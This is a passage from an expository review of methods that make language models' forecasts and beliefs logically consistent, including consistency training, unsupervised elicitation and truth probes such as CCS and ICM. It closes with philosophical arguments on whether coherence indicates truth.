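Yuan and colleagues argue that a program should also consider the reasoning behind the forecasts. The reasoning for one of the election forecasts might be about the candidate's nomination, and for the other, the economy and the polls. A model that reads both can make a better forecast than either, or find that one of them rests on weak evidence.

Their program first has Claude Opus 4.7 write a cluster of related questions for each target. A cluster contains the target's negation, a ladder of events in which each entails the next, and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must occur. Clusters average 7.2 questions, including the target. Another language model checks the relations. Yuan and colleagues examined 150 of the groups it approved, 50 of each type, and found no mistakes, so an error rate above about 6 per cent for any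 one type is unlikely.

GPT-5.1 then searches the web and gives a probability with reasons for each question. The search returns only pages published before the question's release date, so that GPT-5.1 can't look up the answer. Finally, a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, probabilities and reasons in the cluster and gives a new probability for each question. The researchers trained this model to minimize:

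Loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × change from the original forecasts + 0.33 × violations

The Brier score covers only the original questions, because most of the generated questions have no known outcome. The second term is the mean squared change in the forecasts, which discourages large changes. The third term is the squared error for negations and sets of alternatives, and the size of the violation for ladders, with five times the weight.

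The questions come from ForecastBench, which draws them from prediction markets and from databases of figures such as economic statistics and share prices. The test set has 243 market questions and 1,344 database questions released between 10 May and 5 July 2026, after the Qwen model came out. Each type counts for half of the final score. The trained model lowered the Brier score by 9.32 per cent, from 0.1517 to 0.1375. It also reduced violations by 89 per cent for negations, 90 per cent for sets of alternatives and 83 per cent for ladders.

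The next table compares this method with others and with versions of the program that lack one component. A negative number is an improvement on GPT-5.1's original forecasts. The violations shown are for negations and sets of alternatives. The last column gives the p-value for the difference in Brier score from the full method, and a value above 0.05 means the difference could easily be due to chance.

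| Method | Brier score | Violations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.32% | −86% | |
| Without the violations term in the loss | −9.69% | −52% | 0.70 |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.88% | −58% | 0.78 |
| Average of ten runs, without a second model | −6.57% | −42% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 instead of the trained model | −5.83% | −18% | 0.17 |
| Projection | −2.79% | −100% | 0.0014 |
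| Without the reasons | −2.67% | −82% | 0.0002 |
| Moving forecasts towards the cluster's average | −0.88% | −3% | 0.0010 |
| Pushing forecasts away from 0.5 | +1.68% | +28% | 0.0024 |
| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy the relations, without the reasons | +3.98% | −100% | 0.0006 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that all three components (related questions, the violations term and the reasons) are necessary for improving both accuracy and coherence. This is a fair reading of the results for the two goals together, but for accuracy alone the table supports this conclusion only for the reasons.

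### How much of the accuracy gain comes from logic

Removing the violations term made the Brier score slightly better, though the difference could be chance. Replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the target question reduced the gain by 0.44 percentage points, which could also be chance. That version kept nearly the whole gain even though the model had no other claims to compare with the target, and so could not use entailment or contradiction between them. Removing the reasons reduced the gain by 6.65 points, a difference very unlikely to be chance.

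Three of the methods use the probabilities and the relations but not the reasons. Projection improved the Brier score by 2.79 per cent and the trained model without reasons improved it by 2.67 per cent, but GPT-5.1 made its forecasts worse when told to satisfy the relations. The similar gains from projection and the trained model suggest that the relations alone could improve the score by a little under 3 per cent on these questions. However, some of the trained model's gain may have come from learning to correct habitual errors in GPT-5.1's probabilities.

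Averaging ten runs on the target question alone did better than projection with related questions. Averaging is also a projection, because ten forecasts for the same event must be equal, and the nearest set of equal forecasts puts each of them at the average. All ten runs answer the target question, equally well on average, so the improvement is in the target forecast. When projection uses related questions, much of the improvement can be in the forecasts for those questions instead.

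GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on their negations. The squared gap between 1 and the sum of the two forecasts averaged 0.0468. By the formula above, projecting each pair would give both sets of questions a score of about (0.1517 + 0.1765) / 2 − 0.0468 / 4 = 0.152. The score on the negations would improve by about 14 per cent, and the score on the original questions would barely change. On this calculation, projection's gain of 2.79 per cent must have come mainly from the ladders and the sets of alternatives.

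Related questions may still be useful despite the comparison with repeated runs. The full method needed about seven runs of GPT-5.1 for each target, and the version without related questions needed ten. Asking about a different event may also find evidence that another run of the same question would miss. No test gave the trained model only a single forecast of the target with its reasons, so it is unclear how much of the 9 per cent came from reading additional reasons and how much from training on past outcomes.

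Coherence can still be useful when it doesn't improve accuracy. Someone who plans for several possible election results needs forecasts that fit together, and the violations term provided much of this without a measurable loss of accuracy. But pursuing coherence alone can make forecasts worse. In the last row of the table, GPT-5.1 satisfied every relation when told to, and its forecasts of the original questions became 4 per cent worse. It was free to choose any coherent set, and only the nearest one has a guarantee. Even that guarantee covers the cluster as a whole, not the original question on its own.

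## Using consistency to train a model or to read its internal states

The methods described so far do not change the model's own beliefs, so a program has to reconcile related claims again for every new target claim. Yuan and colleagues did train a model, but it only revised another model's forecasts. Researchers have also used the relations between claims to change a model's beliefs through further training, and to look for those beliefs in its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

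### Training a model to obey rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, fine-tune a model to make its answers satisfy given rules. One of their examples is the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Let p be the model's confidence that a daffodil is a flower and q its confidence that a daffodil is mortal. The answers break the rule only if the first is true and the second false. If the two answers are independent, this has a probability of p(1 − q). The loss, called the semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds:

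Loss = −ln[1 − p(1 − q)]

With p at 0.9 and q at 0.3, the rule holds with probability 0.37 and the loss is 0.99. Raising q to 0.8 would lower the loss to 0.20, but lowering p to 0.2 would lower it to 0.15. The model could therefore satisfy the rule by learning that a daffodil is not a flower. To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues also supply the truth values of some facts. If the supplied facts include that a daffodil is a flower, the program counts only the case where both claims are true. The loss becomes −ln(pq), or 1.31 here, and the model can reduce it only by raising p or q.

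Because it assumes independence, the first formula penalises some coherent confidences. For example, it gives a loss of 0.29 when the model's confidence in both claims is 0.5. The loss is zero only if p is 0 or q is 1, so training favours certainty even when the evidence doesn't justify it. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can bias what the model learns.

The smaller version of Macaw was trained on facts and rules about seven of BeliefBank's animals and plants and tested on the other 85. The "premise facts" in the table are mainly those from which conclusions can be derived using the rules. Ordinary fine-tuning used the facts without the rules.

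| Training | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, but corrected by ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Premise facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Premise facts, semantic loss | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5% of all facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 5% of all facts, semantic loss | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 75% of all facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 75% of all facts, semantic loss | 0.95 | 0.98 |

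The fine-tuned model scored 0.03 because about 90 per cent of the facts were false and it had learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. Fine-tuning does not fail in general, since it did as well as the semantic loss when there were plenty of labelled facts. The rules are therefore most useful when labels are scarce. The comparison with ConCoRD also gives the trained model an advantage, because it learned from the rules used to produce part of BeliefBank's answer key.

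### How far the training reaches

Calanzone and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on different types of rule and tested it on every type. In the table, a negation score of 1 means the model always gave opposite answers to a claim and its negation. The contrapositive column shows how often its answers followed rules such as "if an albatross is not a living thing, it is not an organism".

| Rules used in training | F1 | Negation | Implication | Contrapositive |
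|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| None, but with examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Implication | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implications had nearly perfect scores for facts and implications, yet it gave the same answer to a claim and its negation 99 per cent of the time. It seems to have learned which properties go with which animals without learning to account for the word "not". Training on negation alone made the model worse at implications. Training on both gave the best average, but F1 was well below 0.98. Consistency on one type of relation doesn't reliably carry over to another, so training should cover every type that is needed.

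Gains carried over to new subjects. Training on six classes from ConceptNet, such as dogs and boats, raised the model's F1 on members of those classes from 0.21 to 0.72. Its score for negation rose from 0.26 to 0.42, but its score for contrapositives fell from 0.84 to 0.59. On EntailmentBank's science questions, models trained on BeliefBank's implications were more consistent than the original model over several steps of inference. Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on incorrect rules can make a model less consistent and less fluent.

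### Training on the claims that fit together best

In deductive closure training, the model generates the related claims itself, so the method needs no list of rules. The deductive closure of a set of claims is everything that follows from them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, start from a "seed" claim, which the model may also have written. The model writes claims that the seed entails or contradicts and gives its confidence in each. The method then finds the most probable combination of truth values that obeys these relations and fine-tunes the model on the result.

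Suppose the model gives the seed, "country music originated in the United Kingdom", a probability of 0.6. It gives 0.2 to a consequence of the seed, "country music began in Europe", and 0.9 to a contradicting claim, "country music originated in the American South". If the seed is true, the consequence must be true and the contradicting claim false, and the product of the probabilities is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the consequence can be false and the contradicting claim true, which are their more probable values, and the product is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The program therefore rejects the seed, even though the model initially rated it more likely true than false, and trains the model to call it false.

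Akyürek and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on CREAK, the collection of claims that Jung and colleagues also used. In the main test, the model wrote all the training claims, and nobody labelled them.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prompting with four examples | 71.7% |
| Training on seeds alone | 80.0% |
| Training on seeds and related claims | 83.5% |
| The same, without the consistency step | 77.5% |
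| The same, after the model rechecks the relations | 83.7% |

The consistency step helped, since the version without it was significantly worse than the best one. Training on related claims without reconciling them was no better than training on seeds alone. But training on seeds alone gave more than two thirds of the gain, and its score was not significantly below the best. In a separate test on pairs of contradictory claims, the untrained model accepted both claims 34.4 per cent of the time. Training on seeds alone reduced this to 20.4 per cent, and the full method reduced it to 19.2 per cent. Most of this improvement therefore also came without related claims, and may have come from practice at judging claims.

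Training the model also gave higher accuracy than correcting its answers afterwards. When the program generated related claims for each test claim and reconciled them without training, accuracy was 77.7 per cent. When it also generated claims on the same topics and trained the model on the results, accuracy was 85.5 per cent. Both versions had access to the test claims, but not to their labels.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a model can improve by training on its own text if correct answers to seed questions help enough with related ones. Suppose the model answers the seed questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and a related question correctly 40 per cent of the time. If a correct seed answer in the prompt raises the second figure above 50 per cent, training on the generated answers improves the model, because more than 40 per cent of them (0.8 × 0.5) will be correct even if wrong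 seed answers never lead to a right one. The proof leaves out the consistency step and assumes unlimited generated data. It also doesn't apply to subjects on which the model is usually wrong.

The same method can teach a model new facts, in which case the program treats the seeds as true. Models trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is …". After ordinary training on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model correctly answered only 2.2 per cent of the reversed questions, such as who Karen Lawrence's child is. Training on generated consequences raised its accuracy to 48.3 per cent. In two similar tests with descriptions of people, accuracy rose only from 3.7 to 10.7 per cent and from 3.0 to 15.7 per cent. On questions that combine a new fact with other facts, accuracy rose from 0.7 per cent to as much as 41.7 per cent when the model was taught ten new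 facts. When it was taught a thousand, the best result was 15.4 per cent.

### Labelling a whole data set without answers

Deductive closure training considers a small group of claims at a time. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced, labels many claims together and then trains the model on the labels. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

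Score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the program shows the model every label except one and gets the log probability of the missing label. It repeats this for each label and adds up the results. The score is high if the labels follow a pattern that lets the model predict each one from the rest. Simple rules define the contradictions, such as the rule that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

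One of Wen and colleagues' examples has two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four labellings are logically consistent. Two are mixed, with either honesty and cheating or lying and correct code labelled as more harmless. These score lower on mutual predictability because neither fits a single idea of harmlessness. The other two each fit one idea, and the model's understanding of the word "harmless" favours the one in which honesty and correct code are more harmless.

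Trying every labelling would take far too long, so ICM uses a search related to simulated annealing:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. It picks another claim, preferring those with logical relations to claims it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts another, it tries the consistent labels for that pair and keeps the ones with the highest score.
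4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it still accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T gradually decreases.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance when T is 10, but less than 1 per cent when T is 1. So the search can escape poor labellings early on, and it accepts fewer changes that lower the score later. It can also revise earlier labels.

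The third step is necessary because contradictions lower the score only slightly. Wen and colleagues usually start with α at 50. Raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.94 then adds 50 × ln(0.94/0.90) = 2.2 to the score, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2, if the program counts it in both orders.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. The reference labels are the benchmark's own answers, except for Alpaca, where they are ordinary human ratings.

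| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to sums (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Rejecting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the better reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Without training, the models scored between 48 and 60 per cent on the first three tasks, which is close to chance. People scored only 60 per cent on the blogs, so ICM can bring out an ability that human labellers lack. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scores replies, and used the reward model to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. This version did as well on average as one based on human labels, with better scores for chat and safety and worse ones for mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model judged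 both versions, so the comparison was not an independent test of truth.

Removing the logical rules made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca the rules were essential, because without them the program almost always gave every comparison the same label. Identical labels are easy to predict from one another, but here they would mean that reply A was better than reply B and B better than A. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is more important than the logical rules, which mainly prevent this kind of failure.

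*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why this can work. It uses "coherence" for the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, which is closer to mutual support. Maximizing coherence favours labels that have a short description given what the model already knows, and the paper argues that a pre-trained model is the best available guide to which descriptions should be short. On this account, ICM relies on what the model learned in pre-training and can't supply an idea of correctness that the model lacks.

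### Where labelling without answers fails

Wen and colleagues made a task that ICM could not do. They defined the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun" but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because that rule was unrelated to how the model judged poems.

A more serious problem arises when the labels follow a clear but unintended pattern. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using data that differ from the usual benchmarks. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and repeatedly labels the examples, guided by its own previous labels. Earlier work had found that its labels were about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested several kinds of probe.

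One test added an irrelevant feature to one of two solutions to a sum, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with that solution. The methods did worst with the features that stood out most. Another test used prompts to judge either the accuracy or the political leaning of public statements. Most methods did well on political leaning and poorly on accuracy, because political leaning was more prominent.

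Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct examples in the training data. This matters in practice because someone looking for malicious code may have almost only harmless examples. In a third test, they mixed sums with political opinions that have no agreed truth value, to see whether the methods would be confident about the sums and unsure about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three problems. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only sometimes.

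These tests used Llama 3.1 models and didn't run ICM, so they don't show how badly ICM would fail. But ICM's objective has the same weakness, because labels based on political leaning could be highly predictable and, with only a few logical rules to satisfy, free of contradictions.

### Looking for truth inside the model

A model may represent a claim as true and still answer that it is false, for example because it imitates a common mistake. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a representation of truth in the model's activations instead of relying on its answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels. For each question, CCS makes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", runs both through the model and records the activations. It then subtracts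 the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

The probe converts each set of activations into a number between 0 and 1. If that number is the probability that the text is true, the two numbers must add up to 1, because exactly one of the answers is right. Let p be the number for "Yes" and q the number for "No". CCS adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all the questions of:

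Loss = [p − (1 − q)]² + [min(p, q)]²

The first term penalizes p and q for not summing to 1. A useless probe that always gives 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalizes the smaller of the two numbers for being far from 0. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 when p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, and 0.25 when both are 0.5. The probe's answer is the average of p and 1 − q, which is 0.85 in the first example. Projection with squared error would give the same answer.

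Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the CCS loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means true. Burns and colleagues chose the direction that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the right direction without labels, because a probe with true and false swapped would classify "A and B" as true whenever it classified either part as true.

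CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 per cent across ten data sets and five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after an adjustment for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This suggests that the activations can contain a right answer when the model gives a wrong one. However, correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual format may have caused the drop.

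A simpler method casts doubt on whether consistency explains these results. It takes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations for each question, then uses a standard technique, principal component analysis (PCA), to find the direction in which these differences vary most. This method reached 70.1 per cent accuracy without any term requiring probabilities to add up to 1.

### The objection that any feature would do

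CCS depends on the idea that few features of a model other than truth are consistent across a claim and its negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this condition is far too weak to single out truth:

1. Take any feature that each question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of words.
2. Define a probe that gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text if the question has the feature, and the reverse if it lacks it.
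3. The two numbers always add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is 0.
4. One of the numbers is always 0, so the second term is 0 as well.
5. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, although its answers show only whether the number of words is even.

Imperfect probes have the same problem. If a probe assigns 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" on any question, swapping the two values leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the probe's answer from 0.85 to 0.15. Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that for any probe and any set of yes/no answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

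The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that CCS would find them or that a simple linear probe could represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They asked whether film reviews were positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With these words added, CCS and the other methods that don't use labels fell to chance accuracy on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations.

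### What a person would say

The next experiment is more worrying because the added feature resembles a belief. Before the question, the prompt stated that a character, Alice, thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who always answered questions about companies wrongly because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her answer to the final question, but almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer she would have given. PCA was much less affected.

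Checking more logical relations would rule out a probe that detects whether "Banana" or "Shed" was added to a claim. If the words were added at random to "Rex is a poodle" and "Rex is a dog", the probe would sometimes accept the first claim and reject the second. But these checks wouldn't rule out a probe that tracks a person's beliefs. A probe that tracked what a medieval astronomer would say might accept that the Sun goes round the Earth, reject the negation, and accept everything else that follows. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent such beliefs because doing so helps the models predict what people write. They also admit that their Alice probe may have detected only whether the word for her opinion matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

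Burns anticipated this objection in a 2022 essay, arguing that a model would have only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one represented the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people is useful to a model trained on the internet. Researchers would also need some way other than consistency to choose among the listed features.

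Another response is to remove the distracting features first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No" and then implicitly assumes that truth is the most prominent feature left. The paper's method sorts the pairs of activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately. If the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts form two clusters, this should remove most of the difference between them. It would not show whether a remaining belief is the model's or Alice's.

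Wen and colleagues answer the objection with mutual predictability, which requires the labels to fit one concept the model recognizes. ICM was more accurate than CCS by 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 28 on TruthfulQA. A random word is a poor basis for such labels, but later tests by Canavan and colleagues suggest that a political outlook or a character's opinions could be a good one.

### How truth probes respond to other claims

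If a probe measures belief, its output should change when the text provides evidence for or against the claim. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 2 and OLMo models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. In one example, the question is whether New York has its shortest days in December or June, and the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there. The researchers compared the probe's output for an answer alone with its output when the answer followed these premises, the same premises marked as incorrect, unrelated premises, or random characters.

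The table shows average outputs for two probes on Llama 2 7B. Both were trained with labels, one on answers without premises and the other on answers with them.

| What came before the answer | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Premises that support it | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| The same premises, marked incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Premises that contradict it, marked incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |
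| Premises that contradict it | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Premises moved the outputs of both probes in the right direction, even for the probe that had never been trained on premises. But both probes also responded to text that should have made no difference. On average, random characters changed the first probe's output by about as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises changed it by about 90 per cent as much. For the second probe, the figures were 52 per cent for random characters and 58 per cent for unrelated premises. A change in a probe's output after a premise is therefore not good evidence that the model has used the logical relation between the premise and the claim.

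In the rows for premises marked incorrect, the model might accept the prompt's statement that New York is not in the northern hemisphere, or rely on its own belief that it is. The outputs lie between these two possibilities. In the later layers, the instruction-trained version of OLMo was more sensitive than the version without that training to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes a model more likely to represent what the prompt asserts as true, even against its own judgment. A program that used a probe to get confidences would therefore have to present each claim separately, or it might record the prompt's assertions as the model's beliefs.

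Schouten and colleagues also moved Llama 2 13B's activations for a premise towards "false" along the direction a probe had found, without changing the text. Answers that the premise supported then became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and answers that it contradicted became more probable. This result is better evidence than the probe's outputs alone that the model uses something like the truth of one claim when it judges another. It doesn't show whose view of the truth the model uses, and Schouten and colleagues accept that the direction may reflect what people commonly believe.

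## Why a consistent set of beliefs can still be false

A model that has learned a common misconception may also accept everything that follows from it. Its answers are then consistent but false. The correction methods described so far can detect a false belief only where it contradicts true ones. They work when the model's errors are scattered, so that most of the beliefs logically related to a false one are true and together outweigh it.

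Suppose a model answers yes to the false target claim "a bat is a bird" with a confidence of 0.8, and to two true related claims, "a bat has fur" and "a bat suckles its young", with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7. The rules are that no bird has fur and that no bird suckles its young, each with a weight of 1. To keep the target, a MaxSAT solver would have to overturn both of the other answers, for a total penalty of 1.6. The penalty for rejecting the target is only 0.8, so the solver rejects it.

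Now suppose the model is still 0.8 confident in the target but answers no to both related claims, each with 0.9 confidence. The three answers don't conflict, so the solver changes nothing and they score perfectly for consistency. BTProp would even strengthen the mistake. Using the readings measured for GPT-3.5, it would raise the target's probability from 0.38 to 0.56 because the model has low confidence in two claims that contradict the target.

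Enforcing consistency can also make a correct answer wrong. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to the true claim that a bat has fur, but also 0.7 to the false claim that a bat is a bird and 0.6 to the false claim that it has feathers. If the rules exclude fur for birds and for anything with feathers, the solver must reject either the true claim or both false ones. It minimizes the total confidence of the claims it rejects, so it rejects the true claim (0.8) rather than the two false ones (1.3).

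Suppose a target claim has five neighbours, each with one vote, and the model judges each neighbour correctly 80 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, most of the votes are wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If it gets all five right or all five wrong together, most of the votes are wrong 20 per cent of the time. And if the model judges each neighbour correctly only 40 per cent of the time, most of the votes are wrong 68 per cent of the time, even when the errors are independent. The model therefore has to be right about the neighbours more often than not, and its errors must not coincide. Philosophers have studied much the same conditions for witnesses.

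### Witnesses who agree

In a 1946 book, the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their reports together can make it highly probable, even though each may be weak evidence by itself. There are so many possible false stories that unreliable witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his argument.

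Suppose a getaway car is equally likely to be any of 1,000 cars. Each of two witnesses has a 10 per cent chance of having read its number plate, and otherwise names one of the 1,000 cars at random. A witness therefore names a given car with probability 0.1009 if it is the getaway car and 0.0009 if it is not. Each independent report of a car multiplies the odds that it is the getaway car, initially 1 to 999, by about 112. The probability that the named car is the right one is 0.10 after one report and 0.93 after a second, independent report of the same car.

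If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, the probability stays at 0.10. The table shows what happens in between.

| Chance that the second witness copies the first | Probability that they have named the right car |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.10 |

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, notes that a slight dependence between witnesses weakens the effect of their agreement without cancelling it. In this case, a very slight dependence removes about half of the gain from their agreement. Two witnesses who guess independently will rarely name the same wrong car, so if they do name the same wrong car, copying is the more likely explanation, even if the chance of copying is only 1 per cent.

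Olsson calls reports independent if each is directly influenced only by the fact that it reports. Suppose Helen says that a suspect has a gun and Peter says that the suspect is a professional criminal. If their reports are independent and we already know whether the suspect is a criminal, Helen's statement should not change what we expect Peter to say. A language model's answers will often not be independent in this sense, because one passage in the training data can influence its answers to many questions. Lewis excluded stories that their tellers had made up together, comparing them to a novel. REFLEX comes close to that case because it gets its claims, confidences and rules from a single model.

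Lewis also required each witness to have some credibility. Laurence BonJour, who defended the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together, replied in 1985 that independence was enough. Michael Huemer and then Olsson proved him wrong, at least on the usual definitions. If one report alone leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, the witness is equally likely to make it whether the claim is true or false, so the report multiplies the odds by 1. Independent reports each multiply the odds in turn, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged. If two witnesses never saw the number plate, their agreement leaves the probability at 0.001.

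The proof depends on how we define a worthless witness. Huemer later revised his view in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*. He now requires only that a report provide no evidence when the other witness does not support it, and he adopts a weaker definition of independence. With these definitions, agreement can raise the probability of a claim, though he did not show that it must. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, accepts that witnesses need some credibility but argues that BonJour's side can accept this too. Neither reply would help a correction program, because answers that are no better than guesses are not useful to it.

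### Adding a belief that explains the others

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that a set of beliefs can become less likely to be true as a whole even as the beliefs support each other more. In their example, a detective has good evidence against a suspect, but a credible witness says he saw the man two hundred miles away at the time of the crime. The detective then finds evidence that the suspect has an identical twin. The belief about the twin makes the other beliefs fit together, but it is one more belief that could be false.

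In a simpler example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane says that an animal called Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals in a zoo. The zoo has 200 birds, of which 20 cannot fly, and 15 of those 20 are penguins. Of the other 800 animals, 700 cannot fly.

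Before any reports, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 0.020, and the probability that Tweety is both a flightless bird and a penguin is 0.015. Adding a claim to a list can never make the whole list more probable. But these probabilities don't take into account that people have reported the claims. Suppose each independent report is ten times as likely if its claim is true as if it is false.

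| Evidence | Jane's and Carl's claims both true | All three claims true |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Jane and Carl | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Jane, Carl and Rick, all independent | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Jane and Carl, with Rick guessing from what they said | 0.18 | 0.14 |

With Rick's independent report, the longer list has a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.18 for the shorter list without it. Luc Bovens and Olsson made this reply to Klein and Warfield in 2002, using their own example. But if Rick only guessed "penguin" because it would explain what Jane and Carl had said, he has added a claim but no evidence. The same is true of a language model that writes an explanation for its own earlier answers, so Klein and Warfield's warning still applies to it.

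Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, objected that we should assess single beliefs rather than whole sets, because a person can keep a set free of error by believing very little. The detective's belief that the suspect is guilty becomes more probable once the detective knows about the twin, even if the whole set becomes less probable. Correction should also assess single beliefs, since it targets one claim. In the zoo example, an independent report from Rick raises the probability that Tweety is a bird from 0.35 to 0.71, while a guess from him leaves it at 0.35.

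### Why more mutual support need not mean more truth

A measure of mutual support would be useful if it showed which of two sets of answers to trust more. Philosophers have proposed several measures. One divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all are true by what it would be if the claims were independent. These two measures can differ in how they compare two sets of claims. If two witnesses both name the same one of ten equally likely suspects, the first measure gives 1 and Shogenji's gives 10. If both say only that the culprit is one of the same three suspects, the first measure still gives 1, but Shogenji's falls to 3.3 because the agreement is less striking.

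Bovens and Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can, in general, rank sets of claims by how likely they are to be true, even with everything else equal. *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* sets up the problem with independent, partially reliable sources. The two sets being compared have equally reliable sources and the same prior probability that all their claims are true. For some pairs of sets with three claims each, which set is more likely to be true depends on how reliable the sources are.

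For example, two sets of three claims might each have a 0.1 prior probability of being entirely true. In the "lopsided" set, there is a 0.1 probability that exactly one claim is false and a 0.8 probability that all three are false. In the "mixed" set, there is a 0.8 probability that exactly two claims are false and a 0.1 probability that all three are false. A source then reports each claim as true.

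| How many times likelier a report is if its claim is true | Lopsided set entirely true | Mixed set entirely true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With good sources, the main danger is a single false report, which is possible only in the lopsided set. With poor sources, two false reports together are quite likely, which damages the mixed set more. A measure that depends only on the probabilities of the claims must rank the sets the same way in both rows, so it is wrong in one of them.

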